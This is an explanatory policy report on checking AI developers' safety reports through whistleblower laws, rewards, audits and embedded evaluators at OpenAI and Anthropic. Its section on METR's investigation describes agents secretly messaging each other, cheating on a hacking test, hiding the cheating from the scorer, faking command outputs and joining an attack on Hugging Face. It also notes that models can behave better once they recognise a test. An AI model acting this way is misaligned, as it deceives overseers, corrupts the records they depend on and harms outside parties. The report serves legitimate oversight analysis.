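Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer. By early December, no reply had become public, and neither had any lawsuit or retaliation complaint by the three.

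Another allegation in the letter bears more directly on false reports. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Casar asked OpenAI about the break-in over the summer, and the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings. If this is accurate, the employees used the internal route as a policy would recommend, and Congress still received an incomplete account.

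### Would the new laws protect the three researchers?

Their status is probably the easiest part. Safety researchers are likely to count as covered employees if California law governs their contracts.

A bigger problem is that the researchers spoke to Greenblatt and METR, who are not government authorities or OpenAI managers, so SB 53 and section 1102.5 do not protect those disclosures. The federal bill and the EU directive also mainly protect reports to employers and authorities, apart from the directive's exception for going public. A researcher dismissed purely for talking to an outside safety group would have a weak claim under any of these laws, even if everything they said was true and important.

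They would have a better claim if they had also raised concerns internally. Balesni worked with senior executives and the board, and according to the *Journal*, all three campaigned inside OpenAI for models that people can monitor. But at least one of them would need to have told someone with authority that OpenAI was breaking SB 53, for example by failing to follow its own framework, or was creating a catastrophic danger. An email such as "our framework requires monitoring and we have switched it off" would qualify, but a view on design such as "we should keep reasoning readable" probably wouldn't.

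If such a message exists, the case would depend on why OpenAI dismissed the researcher who wrote it. The researcher would have to show that the warning contributed to the decision. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them for the Signal chats alone. How it treated other staff who mishandled information would be strong evidence either way, so the lawmakers' question about other dismissals is useful.

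In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that the document was harmless and that HR had given him an official warning for sharing a memo about security with the board. Companies need to protect their designs from spies and rivals, and safety researchers often need to discuss those designs with outsiders. A company can therefore often point to a plausible breach of confidentiality, whether or not it is the true reason for a dismissal.

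### Why an employee might still stay silent

Many false figures have no obvious witness. Dana could spot the wrong pathogen score because Dana ran the test and read the system card. With training compute, one team may know how much the first training run used, another may know how much reinforcement learning used, and a lawyer may file the total. If the lawyer left out the reinforcement learning figure, neither team would notice unless it saw the filing.

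Confidential reports make false figures harder to catch, because the staff who know the facts may never see the reports. A developer could fix this with little effort by showing each filing to the people who supplied its contents, but SB 53 does not require it to. The Institute for Law & AI points out that developers have one incentive to be open with staff, because employees who know the company has already reported an incident have no reason to report it to the attorney general themselves.

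Employees have a strong financial reason to stay silent, even without an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one. AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares that employees receive over several years, and those who leave or lose their jobs usually forfeit the shares they haven't yet received. If Dana expects another $4 million in shares and sees a 20% chance of being dismissed for reporting the score, the expected cost of reporting it is $800,000. Dana might recover the shares through a successful lawsuit, but only after years, and may struggle to find work at another AI company in the meantime.

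Employees may also fear that handing over evidence will expose them to a lawsuit. SB 53 stops developers from enforcing contracts that block protected disclosures, and a 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither law clearly allows someone to copy thousands of internal files first. Dana would be safer describing the test, its date and where the results are stored, and letting investigators demand the records.

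Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If only five people saw the 31% result, managers who receive an anonymous message about it have only five people to suspect. The Institute for Law & AI expects companies to be able to identify many internal whistleblowers, and notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying. Going to the state is somewhat safer, because California's hotline law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. But once investigators ask the company for that particular test, its managers can suspect the same five people.

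## How often do whistleblowers expose or deter false reports in other industries?

Employees revealed about one in eight of the large corporate frauds detected in the United States between 1996 and 2004, and roughly two-thirds of frauds probably went undetected. Financial rewards seem to make employees more willing to come forward. There is much weaker evidence that legal protection alone has this effect, and California's AI law offers protection but no financial rewards.

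### Who reveals corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies became public. They started with shareholder lawsuits against companies that had at least $750 million in assets, and dropped cases that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They then searched about 800 news articles per case to identify who began exposing the alleged fraud, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower.

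In about 30% of the cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. A 2009 draft of the paper breaks down the other 152 cases.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
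| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees revealed one in six of the frauds, more than any other group. Their true share may be higher, because a fraud that an employee secretly leaked to a reporter counts as the journalist's discovery. The sample also leaves out any fraud that a company stopped early after an internal complaint. Almost all the cases settled without proof that the companies had meant to deceive.

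### How much fraud stays hidden

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed companies. After the scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched those clients for frauds like Enron's.

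Suppose that 3% of Andersen's former clients were found to have committed a fraud that began before the scandal, compared with 1% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny catches at most one fraud in three. The share could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients must have missed some frauds.

The researchers' best estimate of the detection probability is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%, which implies that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The true share could be higher because the detection figure is an upper limit.

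The estimate's weak point is its assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If lax auditing by Andersen allowed some of the extra frauds, ordinary detection works better than the estimate suggests. Earlier research found no difference between Andersen's clients and other companies in how often they had to correct their accounts, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

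Together, the two papers suggest that employees publicly expose about 4% of frauds at large companies, since about a third of frauds are detected and employees expose one in eight of those. This figure is rough because the papers define fraud slightly differently.

### Do companies report more accurately when they fear whistleblowers?

Whistleblowers could still improve a company's reports by deterring its managers from misreporting. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) found that after an employee complained of retaliation for whistleblowing, companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than control companies did. These effects lasted at least two years beyond the year of the complaint. The sample was 317 listed companies whose employees complained to the US Department of Labor between 2003 and 2010,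 according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*.

The study covers only whistleblowers who filed a retaliation complaint, so it can't show what happens when a company listens to an employee or pays one to keep quiet. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came about because managers were nervous. Lee and Qin, accounting researchers at the University of Melbourne, found that companies facing whistleblower allegations paid their auditors significantly more, whether or not the allegations had substance. Companies whose auditors put in more effort were less likely to have to correct that year's accounts later. Part of the benefit of a tip may therefore come from auditors' extra work, and most AI developers' reports have no auditor.

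The possibility of a complaint might also make a company behave better. This effect is difficult to measure because the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the SEC's whistleblower reward programme, applied to all listed US companies at almost the same time, which left no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, instead compared companies by whether they were already covered by a state reward programme. Some states already paid whistleblowers who exposed accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund had invested, so the new programme changed much less for those companies than for the rest.

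Berger and Lee tracked each company's F-score, which uses patterns in its accounts to estimate the risk of a serious misstatement. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, the scores of newly exposed companies fell by up to 22%. In an earlier dissertation on the state laws, Lee found a 7% drop in the probability of accounting fraud. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) summarises another study of the federal programme that reached a similar conclusion with different measures.

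An F-score measures how suspicious a company's accounts look, not whether they are false. A manager who fears exposure might stop cheating, or might cheat in ways that leave the accounts looking normal. AI safety reports have no equivalent measure, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether a whistleblower reward had made the reports more truthful.

Some of the clearest evidence that exposure frightens people who haven't been caught comes from tax havens. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) examines the aftermath of the first leak of customer data from a tax-haven bank. Depositors quickly pulled money out of tax havens, and the banks most involved in tax evasion lost the most market value, while banks with no known ties to evasion lost none. However, few documents inside an AI company could incriminate thousands of people at once, as a leaked customer list can.

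### How the two US programmes pay

The SEC sets each whistleblower award between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). If it expects the largest possible award to be $5 million or less, it normally pays the full 30%. It can pay less if the whistleblower gave little help, took part in the misconduct, waited too long or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. For bigger awards, it mainly considers how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped.

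| Fiscal year (ending 30 September) | Total awarded | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | More than $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | More than $158 million | 65 |

The 2024 figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), which puts total whistleblower awards since the programme began at more than $2.2 billion. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives the latest figures. A few cases can account for much of a year's total, as in 2024, when two people shared about $98 million.

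Most tips to the SEC don't earn an award. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, of which two people sent about 12,000. Excluding those 12,000, it received roughly 300 tips for each person who received an award, although most awards were for tips from earlier years. The SEC denied awards to 275 people that year, and in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 it rejected all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

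The SEC pays every award from a fund of sanctions collected from companies and people who broke securities law. One whistleblower in fiscal 2025 had saved investigators a great deal of time but received no money, because the SEC had not yet collected any. Future awards may also shrink for lack of collected money. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, and the money it obtained through them fell to about $1.1 billion.

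Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower hires a lawyer and sues a company on the government's behalf. The case stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. The whistleblower gets 15% to 25% of any settlement if the department joins, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. The company can owe up to three times what it overcharged. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) reports that whistleblowers filed 12,643 of these suits between 1987 and 2018 and received more than $7 billion.

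Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, measured how much some of these suits saved Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Medicare is a useful comparison for AI because it pays hospitals and doctors largely based on what they report about their own work. For four groups of successful suits, which involved hundreds of defendants, Leder-Luis compared spending on the treatments at issue with spending on similar treatments that the suits didn't affect.

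Over five years the suits saved Medicare $18.9 billion, about ten times the $1.9 billion defendants paid to settle. But these were some of the largest successful suits, so the average suit probably saved much less. Leder-Luis also did not estimate how much fraud there would be without the law.

Whistleblowers can be useful even when investigators already suspect something. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended in higher fines and longer prison sentences. But insiders may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavier punishment anyway.

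### What whistleblowers lose

Dyck and colleagues could identify 17 of the employees who exposed frauds in their sample. In 82% of those cases, the employee reported that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Dey and colleagues studied many more whistleblowers, all of whom had sued under the False Claims Act. More than a third said that their employer had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. People suing a company have a reason to describe it harshly, so the true rate of retaliation may be a little lower.

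Dey and colleagues then used public records to compare up to 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. The whistleblowers' incomes were about 7% to 9% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap remained ten years after the lawsuit. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of that loss.

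This comparison probably understates the financial cost of whistleblowing. The researchers didn't know individual salaries, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. An accountant who lost half their pay but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. The average reward is also misleading. Only 30% of the suits in a 2019 draft by Dey and colleagues settled, so most whistleblowers probably received nothing, while three in Dyck and colleagues' sample collected between $35 million and $70 million each.

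The losses would be far larger at an AI company. For Dana, the imaginary engineer who found the wrong pathogen score, the expected cost of reporting it was $800,000, and a $140,000 reward would cover less than a fifth of that.

### Does protection work without payment?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the best test of protecting whistleblowers without paying them. It banned retaliation and required listed companies to set up anonymous reporting channels. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 18% of frauds before the law and 13% afterwards.

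Most of the drop in employees' share may simply reflect a rise in the share of frauds exposed by auditors. Congress and the accounting profession also gave auditors new duties around the same time, and auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%. That rise would have cut employees' share from 18% to about 15% even if employees had come forward as often as before. The figures show no sign that protection helped, but they are too crude to rule it out.

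The evidence on paying whistleblowers is better. In healthcare, where fraud often means overcharging the government and whistleblowers can sue for a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues checked whether heavy regulation or fewer layers of management in healthcare explained the gap, and the gap remained. But the comparison depends on very few cases, since the percentages imply that employees revealed only about nine of the healthcare frauds.

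Dey and colleagues' study has the most convincing design. Between 1994 and 2012, three appeals-court rulings increased what whistleblowers could win under the False Claims Act, but only in the parts of the country those courts covered. Courts there then received 6.9% more whistleblower suits than courts elsewhere. The rulings changed the rewards but not the rules on retaliation, so this effect comes from payment. Introducing a reward where none exists could have a larger effect than increasing an existing one, which is what this study measured.

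Protecting whistleblowers may be worthwhile even if it persuades few people to speak up. Most of the complaints in Wilde's study predate the SEC's programme, and the reports of the companies involved still improved, though this depended on employees being willing to complain.

### The case against rewards

Critics worry that rewards attract false accusations. Rewards do attract many useless tips, including 12,000 that two people sent the SEC in one year. The SEC can ban people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five in fiscal 2025. Court cases are screened better, because a lawyer who gets paid only if the case succeeds has little reason to take a weak one.

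In 2019, Dey and colleagues thought the 30% settlement rate raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. But by 2021 they had found that when rewards rose, the Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer, and slightly larger shares of suits settled or won the department's support. Many suits fail, then, but larger rewards don't seem to make the average suit worse. Dyck and colleagues similarly found a lower share of frivolous shareholder suits in healthcare than in other industries.

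The worry that rewards encourage delay has more support. An employee who will receive a percentage of the penalty has a reason to let the fraud grow, especially if it is still too small to earn an award. In an experiment by Scheetz and Wall, office workers and managers who knew about the Dodd-Frank rewards appeared more inclined to wait before reporting a fraud. The case was hypothetical, and some participants misunderstood how the SEC calculates awards. But the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025, though some of those whistleblowers may have waited because they were afraid, not because they wanted a larger award.

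Companies also argue that rewards lead employees to bypass internal channels, so managers lose the chance to fix problems themselves. Dey and colleagues found that the share of whistleblowers who had first complained internally did not fall when rewards rose. That share was only about half to begin with, according to the 2019 draft, and employees were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies that lobbied over the SEC's programme had weaker internal compliance systems than those that didn't.

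An employer that ignores complaints gives its staff a reason to report outside the company, even without a financial reward. Employees reported that the company had opened an internal investigation in only 6% of the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied.

### How much of this applies to AI

As with company accounts and medical bills, outsiders who read AI safety reports rely on figures the company produced, while employees learn the truth through their ordinary work. Dyck and colleagues think this easy access to information explains why employees reveal more fraud than the SEC does.

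Many outsiders also study listed companies. Short sellers, analysts and journalists together revealed about 40% of the 152 frauds, but none of them can read a confidential summary that a developer sends to Cal OES. If only employees could expose false AI reports, and they did so as often as employees in finance, about 4% would be exposed. The same calculation with the figures for healthcare, where rewards are available, gives about 10%. Even at 10%, a lie worth $100 million would be profitable unless the company expected to lose at least $1 billion if caught.

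A false report is also more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. A large accounting fraud usually needs several people's help, and many more may notice it. Suppose each employee who knows about a false figure has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 92% if 50 people know, but 23% if only five know, as with Dana's test result.

Employees also need to be sure that a figure is wrong. A hospital that bills for an operation it never performed has plainly lied, but if an engineer thinks the company's compute total omits compute used for discarded training data, the law may not specify whether that compute should be included. Few lawyers would take the engineer's case for a share of an uncertain award.

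The source of the money is the hardest part of these award programs to copy for AI reports. False Claims Act awards come from money the government lost and recovered, but a false compute figure or pathogen score takes no money from the government. An award would have to come from a fine, as the SEC's do. California's fines are too small to fund awards under the SEC's rule, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million. A company can owe at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, so the same rule would pay nothing for exposing a single false statement.

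A state could instead pay a fixed award for a tip that proves a report false and charge large developers to fund it, much as New York will charge them for the running costs of its new AI office. A fixed award would give employees no reason to wait for the problem to grow. But if Dana had a 30% chance of receiving it, the award would have to be about $2.7 million to offset the $800,000 expected cost of reporting. Legislators might balk at paying that much to correct one number.

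## What do audits catch that penalties and tips miss?

Audits can expose false figures that heavy penalties failed to prevent and that no employee reported. They work far better when the audited company doesn't choose and pay its own auditor. AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators into their offices, but so far each company decides who comes, what they can see and how much of the evidence they can publish.

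### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. On paper, the regulator had severe penalties available. It could close factories that exceeded the pollution limits and revoke the licences of auditors who filed false reports.

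But the factories hired and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

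In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly picked about half of 473 factories for a new audit system. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges then turned up unannounced to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

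Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so these factories had the most to fear from an accurate report. Those penalties had existed all along, but the regulator had considered the old audits useless for enforcement and only skimmed them.

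The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced the lottery, the central fund and the repeat measurements together. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Higher pay alone, for instance, would do little if a factory could still bribe its auditor without anyone checking.

Pollution is also easier to audit than most of what AI developers report. Two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. They should also get similar totals when adding up training compute from a log, but they may not agree on whether a model's risk is low.

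### Danish taxpayers

A tax experiment in Denmark shows how much people's honesty depends on whether anyone can check what they report. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of more than 40,000 people with the tax authorities. Officials thoroughly audited half of them and did not audit the other half.

The auditors found almost no evasion on income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported to the authorities, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. An earlier draft, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, gives the rates as 0.3% and 37%. Danish law punishes both kinds of evasion, so the penalties can't explain a gap that large. A taxpayer who understates a salary knows that a computer will compare the figure with the employer's.

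People weren't randomly assigned to different kinds of income, so part of the gap may come from differences between, say, salaried staff and the self-employed. But the true rate for self-reported income could be higher than 37%, because auditors miss some hidden cash.

The rest of the experiment was properly randomised, and it shows that audits also deter underreporting. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, an earlier version of the paper by Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), finds that people whom the authorities had audited reported more income themselves the following year. So did people who received a letter threatening an audit, and letters that stated a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect.

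Someone other than the taxpayer also reported about 95% of Danish income to the tax authority, but regulators don't routinely see a second source for most of what AI developers report. If developers behave at all like Danish taxpayers, I expect most of their false figures to be among those nobody can cross-check.

### Volkswagen's road tests

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that a very large penalty can fail to deter a company that expects to pass the official test. Starting with its 2009 models, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road.

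US law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 for each Volkswagen car involved, or about $18 billion for the roughly 480,000 cars that regulators first identified. Even with a one-in-ten chance of paying that fine, the expected cost was $1.8 billion, so Volkswagen's managers presumably thought they would get away with the fraud or never made this calculation.

In spring 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the back of three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid for the tests and hoped they would show how clean American diesels were. The researchers reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times.

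California's regulator then ran its own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but the emissions stayed high. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. Engineers and managers had known about the software for years, yet no employee appears to have told regulators until August 2015, more than a year after the researchers published their results.

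The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get a car and drive it. Outsiders can similarly test a released AI model and compare its behaviour with the system card. They can't test a model that the developer uses only internally, or find out how much compute went into training.

### When an audit misses the fraud

The regulators' laboratory tests were a kind of outside check, and Volkswagen passed them for years because its cars could detect when they were being tested. Gujarat's factories had a milder version of this advantage. Even under the new system, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly for the day.

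AI models can recognise tests too, and without any instruction from the developer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety group, has worked with OpenAI on how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. If a model behaves better because it has noticed it is being tested, a developer could honestly publish a score that misleads everyone, including its own staff. A second laboratory repeating the test would probably get the same misleading score. To catch the error, an auditor would have to read records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

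An auditor can also be too trusting. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in Asian bank accounts. The accounting firm EY, which Wirecard paid to audit its books, approved them for about a decade. For several years EY reportedly relied on documents from a trustee who supposedly looked after much of the cash, without asking the bank to confirm that the money was there.

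A former Wirecard lawyer, Pav Gill, gave documents to the *Financial Times*, which published allegations of fraud in 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded with a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard then hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to clear its name, but KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify important parts of the business. In June two Philippine banks told EY that documents meant to prove the missing money existed were fake, and Wirecard collapsed within days.

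In this case, a whistleblower and some journalists spotted the problem well before the auditor did. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator barred EY from taking on new audits of listed and other public-interest companies for two years and fined it €500,000, a small sum compared with the missing €1.9 billion. An AI auditor could repeat EY's mistake by accepting a developer's spreadsheet of training compute and checking only that it adds up. To avoid this, the auditor would need to check the original logs or ask the company that rented out the chips.

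### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR published it on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what its agents had done, including the agents' raw reasoning.

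Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages. Within four hours they developed a method for cheating on every task in the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days looking for ways to keep the automatic scorer from detecting the cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked.

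No whistleblower could have reported most of this, because nobody at OpenAI knew it until someone went through the transcripts. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the agents' traffic at more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outsiders' assessment informed the company's own analysis.

The investigators also found that an AI company's records can be false even if no human has altered them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that an agent had deliberately faked. Greenblatt calls the fakes easy to notice, and the investigators saw no sign that agents had managed to alter the original source of the transcripts. Future models might be better at falsifying records, so an auditor who compares a developer's report with its logs will also need to check that the logs are accurate.

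The agreement with OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, and virtually all the data came from that week. Agents had been using similar message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident. The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had deactivated.

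METR's investigators didn't see OpenAI's report on the incident before it came out, and checking its claims, including any about safeguards, was outside their remit. Their work provided valuable new evidence about the agents, but it was not an audit of what OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI was more cooperative within those limits. The investigators had planned two days on site, and the company invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. METR took no payment. METR states in its opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except in a few places that the report marks.

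### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuous access much like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents and verify that the company kept its safety commitments. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started.

Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to leave out sensitive details. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture on narrower terms.

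Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much Anthropic can leave out. The report examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

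METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that an outsider has seen the evidence, which is better than taking Anthropic's word for it. But nobody outside the two organisations can check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion.

Audits can correct a report without anyone proving it false. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger of models automating AI research, and expected the company to change the public version afterwards. Preparing for a review can also uncover problems. Anthropic's staff found the batch of transcripts that led to its fourth break-in only because they were collecting material for METR. No fine or tip would have turned up that batch, since nobody knew it was missing.

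### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise in September. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before anyone made them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay makes sense for a security hole that a criminal could use, but less so for a false figure in a system card, because readers keep relying on the figure in the meantime.

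OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four groups on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo and Transluce have published fairly full accounts of their terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
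| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models secretly work against their developer | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and must confirm what staff say | OpenAI can redact non-public information and bars results on internal-only models |

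Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused.

The most serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so Transluce couldn't publish its findings about a model like that. The public would have to rely on OpenAI's account of these models, which outsiders can't test. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but, as far as its terms show, not to any government.

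Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will examine training, testing and internal use at OpenAI. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the team can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

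This rule might also help audits turn vague reassurances into specific statements that a prosecutor could use. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that monitoring was switched off for a week in October, and OpenAI formally replies that it never was. If Apollo publishes that reply, OpenAI has made a specific statement about how it manages risk, and could face penalties in California if the statement is false.

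Critics think the access is too narrow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

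Embedded assessors could be a good channel for tips, but OpenAI's current rules make them a poor one. An engineer who has just seen OpenAI dismiss three colleagues in a dispute over contact with outsiders may not want the company to know about a conversation with an assessor. State whistleblower law also wouldn't clearly protect that conversation, since an assessor is neither a manager nor a public authority.

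The restrictions may also affect the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. An inconclusive report would still be useful if it explained which records were missing. But OpenAI could truthfully announce that outside experts had assessed its models, and few readers would check what the experts had been unable to see.

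### Does any law require an audit?

No law in force by early December 2026 appears to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. California dropped the audits in SB 1047 and again in SB 53, and the state's new system of independent assessment is voluntary. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require audits either. The FRONTIER Act, which provides for reviews by licensed assessors every six months, is still a bill.

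The European Union comes closest. The safety chapter of its voluntary code of practice commits signatories to having qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, as well as testing the models themselves. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it looks for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

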